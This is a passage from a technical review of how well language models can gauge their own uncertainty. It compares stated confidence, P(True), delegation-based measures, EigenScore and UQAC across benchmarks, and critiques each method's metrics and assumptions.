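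P(True) beats stated confidence in 27 of the 32 comparisons, most consistently in mathematics. On Qwen3 8B its AUROC is 0.7725, against 0.5386 for stated confidence. Both checks used the same model and the same written solution, including the working, so the solution must have contained clues to its correctness that the stated number did not reflect. On GSM8K, one of the two mathematics datasets, stated confidence scored exactly 0.5000, the same as if the model had given every answer the same number.

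The comparison with P(True) isn't perfectly even, because the P(True) prompt allows the model to write something before its grade. The model apparently often did so, since in a test on Llama 3.2 3B a P(True) verdict took 68.3 extra tokens per answer on average, compared with 3.2 for a stated confidence. Some of P(True)'s advantage may therefore come from a short written review of the answer. In the same test, the running time for 100 answers was 11 seconds for stated confidence, 174 for P(True) and 444 for the similarity of repeated answers.

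P(True) is close to guessing on multilingual reading questions for three of the four models. The errors there are detectable, since perplexity scores 0.79 on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.52 for P(True). The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, because the model judges little more than a letter, but it can't be all of it, because Qwen3 8B's P(True) scores 0.76 on English multiple-choice science questions and only 0.54 on the multilingual ones. P(True) also does worse than stated confidence on the Qwen3 models when the answer has to follow retrieved documents, and on every model tested with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.71 with stated confidence and 0.55 with P(True).

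AUROCs near 0.5 may also be slightly inflated. Li and colleagues use a rule to decide whether a high or a low raw score means more risk, and they report no AUROC below 0.5, which suggests that they reverse any score that ranks answers the wrong way round. A detector that rated correct answers as slightly riskier than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.47, would then appear as 0.53. Someone using the detector on new answers without labels could not make that correction.

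Some of the test sets are also small. The programming set HumanEval had only 33 scored answers from Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% interval for P(True) runs from 0.73 to 0.97. With 1,964 trivia answers, the interval narrows to 0.74–0.78, and the interval for stated confidence is slightly lower at 0.72–0.76.

Li and colleagues also ran seven of the datasets, none of them mathematical, on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Averaging their results on those seven datasets gives a rough idea of the effect of size:

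| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.610 | 0.704 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.685 | 0.722 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.707 | 0.740 | 0.033 |

Stated confidence improves more than P(True) does as models get larger, and most of that improvement occurs between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The three models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

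### Stated confidence in frontier models

On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts, each model gives an answer and a confidence. The leaderboard sorts the answers into groups by confidence and reports

calibration error = √( Σ_b (n_b / n) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² )

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the group's average confidence and its accuracy, both in percent. When the test came out, models had errors above 80 and accuracies below 10%. Of the ten most accurate models now on the leaderboard, nine have a published error, and these range from 20 to 57.

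Part of that improvement may have little to do with self-assessment. A model that wrote "94%" after every answer would have an error of 86 if it were right 8% of the time and 39 if it were right 55% of the time. The most accurate model on the leaderboard is right 54.8% of the time and has an error of 39, so it could have stated the same confidence every time, though other patterns would also fit. The runner-up is right 46.5% of the time and has an error of only 20. Its average confidence can't have been above 66.5%, so it must have expressed real doubt about many answers. The test is also harsh, because the organisers only considered questions that several leading models had already got wrong.

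ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. They gave 15 models 200 private questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts no model could have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

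A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and the volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying the confidence from question to question therefore cut the volunteer's score by about half and Gemini's by about 28%. One person is a weak basis for comparison, and the volunteer could see whether a search had found anything. The unknowable questions also make the task easier for everyone, because a model can recognise the type of question without assessing its own knowledge, the kind of shortcut that Seo and colleagues warn about.

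The same model can be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points, but GPT-5.6-sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked GPT-5.6-sol questions about financial documents. When given only the relevant documents, it rated its confidence at 90 or above on all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated on those questions, with an average confidence of about 92 and an accuracy of 89.4%, and the answers it rated in the eighties were right less often than those it rated in the nineties.

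Sánchez's results come from 41 questions, each asked three times, and they depend on the grading. His automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When he hid the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, the six models stated a confidence of 80 or more in 72% of the answers that were marked wrong and had a readable confidence. Under a provisional regrading, that share fell to about half.

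Few studies of recent models report AUROC. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the much smaller GPT-5-nano on 108 medical questions. GPT-5 was right 94.4% of the time, which leaves only six wrong answers, so a single unusual error could move its AUROC by several hundredths. GPT-5-nano made about 31 errors, so its figure is more dependable. The benchmark was too easy to test GPT-5.5's confidence, a problem that will often arise with strong models because such a test needs wrong answers.

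Developers can compare a model's stated confidence with other evidence of its uncertainty. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This resembles the separation that Miao and Ungar measured, though Claude Opus 5 is a much larger model.

### Confidence inferred from choices

Researchers can also give the model a decision that should depend on its confidence, instead of asking for a number. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the forum LessWrong, a model first takes a test to establish which questions it can answer. It then sees the questions again in a game, where it either answers each one or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is to get the team as many right answers as possible, so the model should pass the teammate the questions it would get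 wrong.

Eight of the 11 models gained accuracy this way on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. Much of this difference came from the question format. When the researchers added answer options to the factual questions, several models that had failed succeeded, and removing the options from the science questions made most models do worse.

Accuracy in the game also depends on how readily a model delegates. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too few. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between a model's choice to delegate and whether it had answered correctly on the first test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong. The highest correlation was 0.32. At that level, a model that knew half the answers and delegated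 half the questions would make the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation may overstate how well models assess themselves, because they can use surface clues such as the length of a question. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their own success and to decide whether to take on tasks where failure was costly. Every model was overconfident, although most predicted success better than chance. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

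Training can improve such choices. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had small open models choose between solving a problem and delegating it before attempting an answer. They sampled five answers to each problem to determine which choice was right. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They scored the choices with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and those it cannot. Before training, four Qwen3 models scored 0.49 to 0.53 on mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct choice raised these scores to between 0.75 and 0.80 and left the models' ability to solve the problems almost unchanged.

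Training the models to copy the correct labels was much more damaging. Six models trained this way kept an average of 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. Training on written explanations as well as the labels did less harm, but one model trained on both chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Its overall confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, yet only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

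## EigenScore: comparing internal states across repeated answers

A model's uncertainty can also be estimated from how much its answers to the same question vary, without asking how confident it is. If it gives the same opening year for the Brooklyn Bridge ten times out of ten, it has probably learned a year, though not necessarily the right one, whereas if it gives six different years, it is probably guessing. SelfCheckGPT compares the texts of such repeated answers. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced EigenScore, which compares the hidden states behind the answers instead. They expected hidden states to hold more of an answer's meaning than its wording does.

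### From ten answers to one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Sample K answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues used ten.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state of its last token at the model's middle layer. Each answer is now one vector.
3. Subtract from each vector the average of its own numbers, then multiply every pair of vectors together. The results fill a K × K table called the covariance matrix, Σ, in which a large entry means that two answers have similar vectors.
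4. Add a small number, α = 0.001, to each entry on the diagonal. Without this regulariser, identical answers would produce eigenvalues of 0, which have no logarithm.
5. Find the K eigenvalues of the matrix, written λ, and average their logarithms.

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σ_i log λ_i

The second Σ in the formula is an ordinary sum, and I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each eigenvalue measures how far the vectors extend in one independent direction. If all the answers' vectors point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to 0, so their logarithms are very negative. A higher score means more spread and therefore a higher risk of hallucination.

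With two answers whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, the eigenvalues before step 4 are 1 + c and 1 − c. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| The two answers | c | Eigenvalues before step 4 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 1 | 2 and 0 | (ln 2.001 + ln 0.001) / 2 = −3.11 |
| nearly agree | 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 | (ln 1.901 + ln 0.101) / 2 = −0.83 |
| differ | 0 | 1 and 1 | (ln 1.001 + ln 1.001) / 2 = 0.00 |

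The product of the two eigenvalues is the squared area of the parallelogram that the vectors form. When the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the parallelogram is thin and the logarithm of its area is very low. The vectors for ten answers form a ten-dimensional version of this shape.

Chen and colleagues also justify the formula with information theory. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant gives the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, up to a scale and a constant. EigenScore matches this entropy only loosely, because step 3 subtracts the average of each vector's own numbers rather than the average vector across answers. Ten identical answers therefore still produce one large eigenvalue, but would produce none if step 3 subtracted the average vector.

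### Meaning and wording in the same score

Chen and colleagues published the sampled answers behind several EigenScores, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and questions that people had typed into Google. The scores are consistent with base-10 logarithms. The choice of base changes the scale but not the ranking. The researchers treated anything scoring above −1.74 as a hallucination.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | EigenScore | Flagged |
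|---|---|---|---|
| From whom did the United States win independence? | "england", "britain" and "great britain" | −2.23 | no |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | five name Joseph Welch, five name McCarthy or Stalin | −1.85 | no |
| When did they stop saying Mass in Latin? | nine say 1969 in various wordings, one says 1965 | −1.59 | yes |

The first case shows EigenScore's intended advantage. A word-overlap measure flagged those answers because their wording differed, while EigenScore scored them as nearly the same.

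The scores for the other two cases are harder to defend. Half the samples about the quotation name the wrong person, yet they score as safer than the Latin Mass samples, nine out of ten of which agree on the year. Identical texts have identical vectors, so every exact repeat leaves an eigenvalue at the floor of 0.001, whose base-10 logarithm of −3 lowers the score. The answers about the quotation have only five distinct wordings, compared with six for the Latin Mass. EigenScore therefore partly measures how many different ways the model phrased its answers.

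### The original results and later tests

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on three early open models: LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OPT with 6.7 billion. They counted an answer as correct if a separate language model found it sufficiently similar to the reference answer. The AUROC values for the smaller LLaMA model were:

| Questions | Perplexity | Word overlap between samples | EigenScore |
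|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| Single questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

EigenScore outperformed the other methods most clearly on questions about a passage. On trivia, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better and required only one answer. Vectors from the middle layers worked better than those from the first or last layers, and performance improved with more sampled answers, up to about 15. The matrix calculation and the clipping of extreme values described below took only 0.06 seconds per question, so nearly all the extra time was spent generating the answers.

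Later tests were less favourable. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the effect of ROUGE-L, which researchers often use to label answers right or wrong by their word overlap with a reference answer. Long answers get low ROUGE scores even when they are right, so they can be labelled wrong. EigenScore also rises with length, with correlations of 0.83 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 on Mistral 7B, perhaps because long answers rarely repeat word for word. A detector that mostly measures length will therefore look accurate when tested against these labels.

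When GPT-4o-mini judged correctness instead, EigenScore's average AUROC over three datasets fell from 0.763 to 0.686 on Llama and from 0.817 to 0.656 on Mistral. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised these averages to 0.747 and 0.694. Under the same conditions, the average token count of the sampled answers alone scored 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral, which was higher than EigenScore on Mistral. These drops cannot simply be subtracted from the figures Chen and colleagues reported, because *The Illusion of Progress* used newer models and Chen and colleagues also reported results with two other correctness measures.

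OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests more directly whether hidden states help, because it includes a method that compares the same sampled answers by word overlap alone. Across eight kinds of task and four models, word overlap beat EigenScore in 25 of 32 comparisons, including question answering on every model. EigenScore's best result was 0.82, on mathematics with Qwen3 14B, where word overlap also scored 0.82. EigenScore beat word overlap mainly on programming.

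Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer. Chen and colleagues had found that more samples and the last token's hidden state worked better, so OpenHalDet may understate what EigenScore can do. But OpenHalDet's results give little support to the original claim that comparing hidden states is better than comparing words.

### When every answer repeats the same mistake

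When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA answered "the detroit red wings" ten times, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. EigenScore gave these answers −2.63, well below the cut-off for flagging a hallucination. It also gave −2.63 to ten repetitions of "electors", the correct name for the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor. Ten identical vectors produce one large eigenvalue and nine at the minimum value, whether or not the answer is correct.

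Chen and colleagues proposed feature clipping to reduce this problem. They observed that the model's second-to-last layer often contained a few extreme values, and suspected that these made overconfident, repetitive answers more likely. Their method stores the hidden states of 3,000 tokens and uses them to set cut-offs for the highest and lowest 0.2% of values at each position in the vector. It then replaces any value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself. If the cut-offs are −4 and 5, for example, a value of 12 becomes 5. EigenScore uses the middle layer, which comes before the clipped layer, so clipping affects the score by changing which words the model samples.

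The benefit was small. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four comparisons. The three published examples are also less convincing than they first appear:

- Asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky", the model had repeated "freddie mercury". After clipping, the correct singer, Clare Torry, appeared among the samples under a slightly different spelling, but the score of −2.38 was still too low to flag the answer.
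- Asked for the top five wine-producing states, the model had repeated "California". Clipping produced a mixture of states and EigenScore flagged the answer. The dataset's reference answer was "Washington", although California is the largest producer.
- Asked "who are you in assassin's creed 4", the model had repeated "Edward Kenway", who is the game's main character. Clipping again produced a mixture, which EigenScore flagged. The reference answer was "third-person perspective".

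Chen and colleagues counted the last two as successes, but in both cases clipping made a reasonable answer look like a hallucination. The only clear error of the three remained undetected.

Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, did worst on repeated errors in the tests by Tan and colleagues. They did not test EigenScore, but it also assumes that agreement is a sign of correctness. Classifiers trained on the same models' hidden states still scored 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Hidden states can therefore contain evidence about a repeated error, but EigenScore discards this evidence because it only measures how similar the states are. Unlike EigenScore, the classifiers need labelled examples.

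Some false answers may be consistent because the model produces them in much the same way as true ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated hallucinations that draw on what the model has learned about a question's subject from those with little connection to that knowledge. A check of how well five answers agreed scored about 0.84 on the weakly connected hallucinations and only 0.62 on those that draw on the model's knowledge.

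Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied consistency across prompts. They gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in different formats, for instance with the options reordered, and checked whether the models kept their answers. They then tested whether the average scores of four detectors, which did not include EigenScore, differed between groups of answers. Across three datasets, the scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors were consistent, none of the detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors measure consistency and not correctness. That is a little too strong, since half the tests did find a difference between right and wrong answers, but the detectors clearly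 tracked consistency more than correctness.

The ranking can even reverse. *DECK* (2026) tested GPT-4o on SelfAware, the dataset of unanswerable questions that Seo and colleagues criticised. Of 15 scoring methods, 13 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fabricated answers as safer than appropriate responses. The AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331 on SelfAware. *DECK* could not test EigenScore on GPT-4o because the model's hidden states are not public, and a small test on the hidden states of an open model was inconclusive.

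### One vector for a whole answer

EigenScore compares whole answers and does not divide them into steps. If the bridge question produces ten reasoning traces of four lines each, the matrix has one row and one column for each of the ten traces, and none for individual lines. The last token's hidden state can carry information from earlier lines through attention, but the formula uses that information only to compare whole traces.

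Suppose one trace gives the correct years, 1889 and 1883, and concludes that the Brooklyn Bridge opened first. Another gives the wrong years, 1899 and 1893, but reaches the same conclusion. Both traces end with the same words, so their last hidden states may be very similar, and the score may indicate low risk despite the two false steps. If the hidden states did differ, the score would rise, but it could not show whether the cause was a date, an invalid inference or a change of wording.

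The averaging that Li and colleagues use does not help EigenScore examine individual steps. Each token's vector depends on the text before it, but the average of the vectors does not depend on their order, and a false date accounts for only a few of the many tokens in a long trace. Sun and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.75 for EigenScore on reasoning traces, so it can provide a signal about a whole trace without examining its steps.

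Chen and colleagues judge one answer by the spread of ten other samples, so the score doesn't depend on what that answer says. For the question about the "sense of decency" quotation, the model correctly answered Joseph Welch, although half the samples named someone else. If it had answered "Joseph McCarthy", the same samples would have produced the same score. EigenScore therefore estimates how consistently the model answers a question, and the user has to assume that this estimate applies to the answer shown.

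### Agreement or self-awareness

Sun and colleagues call EigenScore a self-awareness method because it uses internal representations. They put SelfCheckGPT in a different category, although it also compares repeated answers. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) instead lists EigenScore with SelfCheckGPT as a consistency-based method, and *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) calls INSIDE a hybrid of internal-state and consistency-based approaches.

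Sun and colleagues' label has some merit. The samples come from the model under test, and their spread depends on what that model has learned, so the score contains information about the model itself. But the model never assesses its answers. An outside program collects the vectors and does the arithmetic. The formula would work the same way if a second model read the same ten answers and supplied the vectors.

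"Agreement score" would be a more accurate name and less likely to mislead users. Readers told that a self-awareness method found a low risk of hallucination may think the model has checked its answer, but the score only indicates that the model would probably give much the same answer again.

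## UQAC: tracing attention back from the answer through the reasoning

Unlike EigenScore, UQAC (short for Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain) needs only one answer, together with the trace that led to it. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, designed it for models that reason before they answer. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who built OpenHalDet.)

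### How a written trace inflates the answer's probability

In the bridge example, the last line of the trace ends "so the Eiffel Tower came first". The model then assigns "the Eiffel Tower" a probability close to 1 in its final answer, because almost any other answer would contradict that line. Any uncertainty would have been about the date in step 3, but the trace already contains a date by the time the model answers, so the answer's probability no longer reflects that uncertainty.

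Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning, which they studied in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct length is 2 inches, but the model's confidence in its answer of 3 inches rises sharply as the trace converges on it. Across their tests, confidence rose at nearly the same rate for wrong answers as for right ones. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so trace length did not cause the rise.

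They tested the explanation on 3,900 questions where the answer appeared in the trace, masking every mention of it and recalculating the probability of the same final answer. The prediction rejection ratio measures how well these probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The ratio was 0.141 with the trace intact and 0.475 with the mentions masked, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without any trace. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

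The table gives the same ratio on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, for two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Score | Standard model, no trace | Standard model, asked to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| P(True) | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

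The answer's probability became less informative as accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% and then 80.3%. Agreement between samples became more informative, presumably because each sample has its own trace and can reach a different conclusion.

### Summing over the traces a model could have written

Li, Qiang and colleagues want the probability of the answer given only the question, without assuming that the model has already written a particular trace:

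P(answer | question) = Σ_traces P(answer | trace, question) × P(trace | question)

The sum has the same form as the one that ChainPoll's votes estimate, with traces in place of explanations. Suppose the bridge trace depends on one uncertain token. The model gives 1893 a probability of 0.7, and after that date it answers "the Eiffel Tower" with probability 0.99. It gives 1883 a probability of 0.3, and after that date the same answer has a probability of only 0.10. The sum is

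0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.693 + 0.030 = 0.723

The trace containing 1893 gives 0.99 on its own. The lower figure also accounts for the chance that the model would have recalled the other date and changed its answer.

Nobody can compute the full sum for a real trace, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10,000²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁰⁰, possible traces of 200 tokens. A researcher can estimate the sum by sampling a few complete traces and counting how often they lead to the same answer, but each sample takes as much computation as generating the original response. UQAC instead identifies the few tokens in the existing trace that mattered most to the answer, and includes alternatives only to those tokens.

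### Building the attention chain

The algorithm works backwards from the answer:

1. Start with the answer's tokens. For each one, take the attention weights the model used when it generated that token. A model has many attention heads, units that compute separate sets of weights in parallel, so there are many sets for each token.
2. Correct for position. Models tend to give high weights to the latest tokens and to the very first one, whatever they mean. Multiply the weights of the ten latest tokens by factors that fall from 0.94 to 0.17 for the most recent, set the first token's weight to 0, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
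3. Keep the 16 heads with the lowest entropy, −Σ α log α, where α is an attention weight. A head with weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39 (using natural logarithms), while one that spreads its weight evenly over three tokens has 1.10. Low entropy therefore picks out heads that concentrate on a few tokens.
4. For each earlier token, take its highest weight among those heads and add up the results for all the tokens being traced. Select at most three tokens with the highest totals, leaving out common words such as "the". Once the chain has at least five tokens, a total must also exceed 0.5.
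5. Trace back from the selected tokens in the same way, and continue until the search finds no new tokens in the trace. By then it has usually reached the question.
6. Compare the model's last-layer vectors for the collected tokens with those for the answer, and keep the ten most similar tokens at most.
7. For each remaining token, find the alternatives to which the model gave a probability above 0.01. Substitute one at a time, calculate the joint probability of the chain and the answer, and add these values to the joint probability of the original chain.

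The limits in the last two steps leave about seven versions on average, including the original. The model can evaluate them in parallel, since it doesn't have to write any new text.

That saving makes the total less accurate. In the exact sum, which comes to 0.723, a model that wrote 1883 in step 3 would go on to write a different step 4. UQAC changes the token but leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, so the next line still reads "1889 is earlier than 1893, so the Eiffel Tower came first". The answer could then keep a probability near 0.99 instead of dropping to 0.10, which would bring the total back to 0.99. If the chain also includes the date in step 4, that date becomes very unlikely after 1883, so the alternative adds almost nothing and the total is about 0.69.

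### What the experiments found

Li, Qiang and colleagues tested nine open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families plus a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, 23 tasks in logic, mathematics and common sense). They measured AUROC and expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across 20 groups of answers.

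Each cell gives the AUROC first and the calibration error, in percentage points, second.

| Score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, given the trace | 0.607 / 48.4 | 0.739 / 43.7 | 0.661 / 38.1 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 / 50.0 | 0.790 / 50.0 | 0.636 / 45.3 |
| Stated confidence | 0.549 / 42.9 | 0.574 / 45.1 | 0.582 / 39.7 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.664 / 28.9 | 0.795 / 15.8 | 0.795 / 31.6 |
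| UQAC without alternatives (steps 1–6) | 0.607 / 28.0 | 0.680 / 21.6 | 0.651 / 22.1 |
| UQAC with alternatives (steps 1–7) | 0.613 / 33.6 | 0.695 / 25.8 | 0.667 / 24.2 |

UQAC improves calibration but not ranking. Its AUROC is within 0.01 of the plain answer probability's on GSM8K and BBH, and 0.044 lower on MATH. The published MATH averages seem to leave out two of the nine models, Qwen2.5 7B and the DeepSeek-R1 distillation. Including them widens the gap to 0.064, with 0.752 for the answer probability and 0.688 for UQAC. The AUROC for agreement on BBH may be a copying error, because it matches the MATH value exactly, including the margin of error.

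The probability of the whole response ranks mathematics answers well simply because it shrinks with length and wrong solutions tend to be longer. Its values are too close to 0 to use as confidence levels.

These results also qualify what Welch and colleagues found. On MATH, the plain answer probability kept a respectable AUROC even though a written trace had pushed most of its values close to 1. Inflation can leave the order of the answers largely intact, as in the earlier AUROC example. For the DeepSeek-R1 distillation, the only model in the study trained to write long traces, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.814 on MATH with a calibration error of 44.9, while UQAC had an AUROC of 0.699 with an error of 27.9. Li, Qiang and colleagues limited this model to about 1,500 tokens on mathematics problems and dropped responses without a readable answer, so the test provides little evidence about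 very long traces.

The calibration results are harder to interpret because the test sample contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each model and dataset. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Its calibration error is 0 in normal use but 40 percentage points on the balanced sample, where only half the answers are right. This design favours any method that lowers high confidence values. It may also partly explain why UQAC's calibration error was higher where models were more accurate (a correlation of 0.76).

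UQAC lowers confidence partly by multiplying more probabilities together. Ten chain tokens with a probability of 0.97 each have a joint probability of 0.74, before counting the answer. Step 7 can only raise the total, which should bring it closer to the intended sum, yet it worsens calibration on all three datasets. Some of UQAC's advantage over the plain answer probability therefore seems to come from lowering the confidence scores, not from estimating the sum better. A simple rescaling, such as the temperature adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues used, might work about as well, although it needs labelled answers to set the temperature. Li, Qiang and colleagues did not compare UQAC with such a rescaling.

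For responses of about 500 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, UQAC added only a little to the normal running time, less than asking the model to state its confidence did. Sampling five answers took far longer, but it was better calibrated on mathematics overall and usually ranked answers better.

Independent evidence on UQAC is indirect. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) included it among 27 methods for predicting when a model will click on the wrong part of a screen. As a group, attention-based methods had lower AUROCs with specialised models than with general ones on every dataset, while methods based on hidden states were the most stable. Choosing where to click involves much less written reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, so UQAC might do better on the tasks it was designed for.

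### Using the reasoning without judging it

Sun and colleagues tested UQAC on ReTruthQA, and their criticism that such methods don't analyze reasoning is partly right about UQAC. The algorithm needs the reasoning trace, because it follows attention through the trace and uses the probabilities of particular tokens in it. But it doesn't check whether a date is true or whether a conclusion follows.

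Computing the exact sum would not change this. The formula sums over all traces that lead to an answer, including those that reach it through false statements or invalid inferences. A trace with two errors that cancel out counts as much as an equally probable sound one. Li, Qiang and colleagues chose this target because they wanted to measure the model's confidence in its final answer and considered it unnecessary for that to depend on one particular trace.

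The attention chain could still give a reader clues about where the model was uncertain. If it included 1893 with a probability of 0.7, a program could highlight that token, but the highlight wouldn't show whether the step was correct. A model that had firmly learned the wrong date might give 1893 a probability of 0.995. No alternative could then exceed 0.01, and UQAC would report high confidence in a false answer, much as EigenScore does when every sample repeats the same mistake. UQAC can also report low confidence in a correct answer when the model splits probability between two equally correct ways to continue.

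In *ChainUQ*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly object that scoring a trace as a whole can hide failures in individual steps. Their method starts with a confidence score computed from hidden states. A second, larger model then judges whether each claim in the trace is supported by the supplied context, fits the earlier steps and helps establish the conclusion. A trained program uses these judgements and other statistics about the trace to adjust the score. Yu and colleagues report an average relative gain in AUROC of 3.1% over earlier methods, which would raise 0.800 to about 0.825, and reductions in calibration error of up to 45%. The gain in AUROC is modest, and the method is not purely self-assessment because it relies on a second model. ChainUQ still returns a single number with the answer, although a developer could also show users the judgements of each step.

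### Whether attention shows what influenced the answer

UQAC assumes that the tokens with the most attention are the ones that shaped the answer. Researchers debated this assumption before reasoning models existed, in studies of much simpler networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance. They also found very different sets of weights that produced the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation. The alternative weights performed poorly on a diagnostic test that Wiegreffe and Pinter designed, so the existence of those weights does not prove that the model's actual weights are uninformative.

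In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared attention with influence in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used 20 traces from ten difficult mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. To measure each sentence's influence, they had the model continue the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, and compared what followed. They measured attention using heads that focus on a few sentences, similar to the low-entropy heads UQAC selects. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have more influence on later ones, but the correlation was only 0.22. Noise in the measure of influence may partly explain this weak correlation. The researchers also ran a more direct causal test, blocking all attention to a sentence and measuring how later sentences changed, and its results had a correlation of just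 0.20 with those from the repeated continuations.

Their results for different kinds of sentence are more worrying for UQAC. Sentences that planned the solution or reconsidered earlier work received the most attention from the concentrated heads, and calculations received very little. Yet calculations changed the model's answer most when the researchers interrupted it and made it answer at once. A method that follows attention could therefore miss an arithmetic error that determined the result. UQAC may still find calculations that get little attention from those heads, because it traces attention from the answer's tokens and not from the whole later trace, but nobody seems to have tested this.

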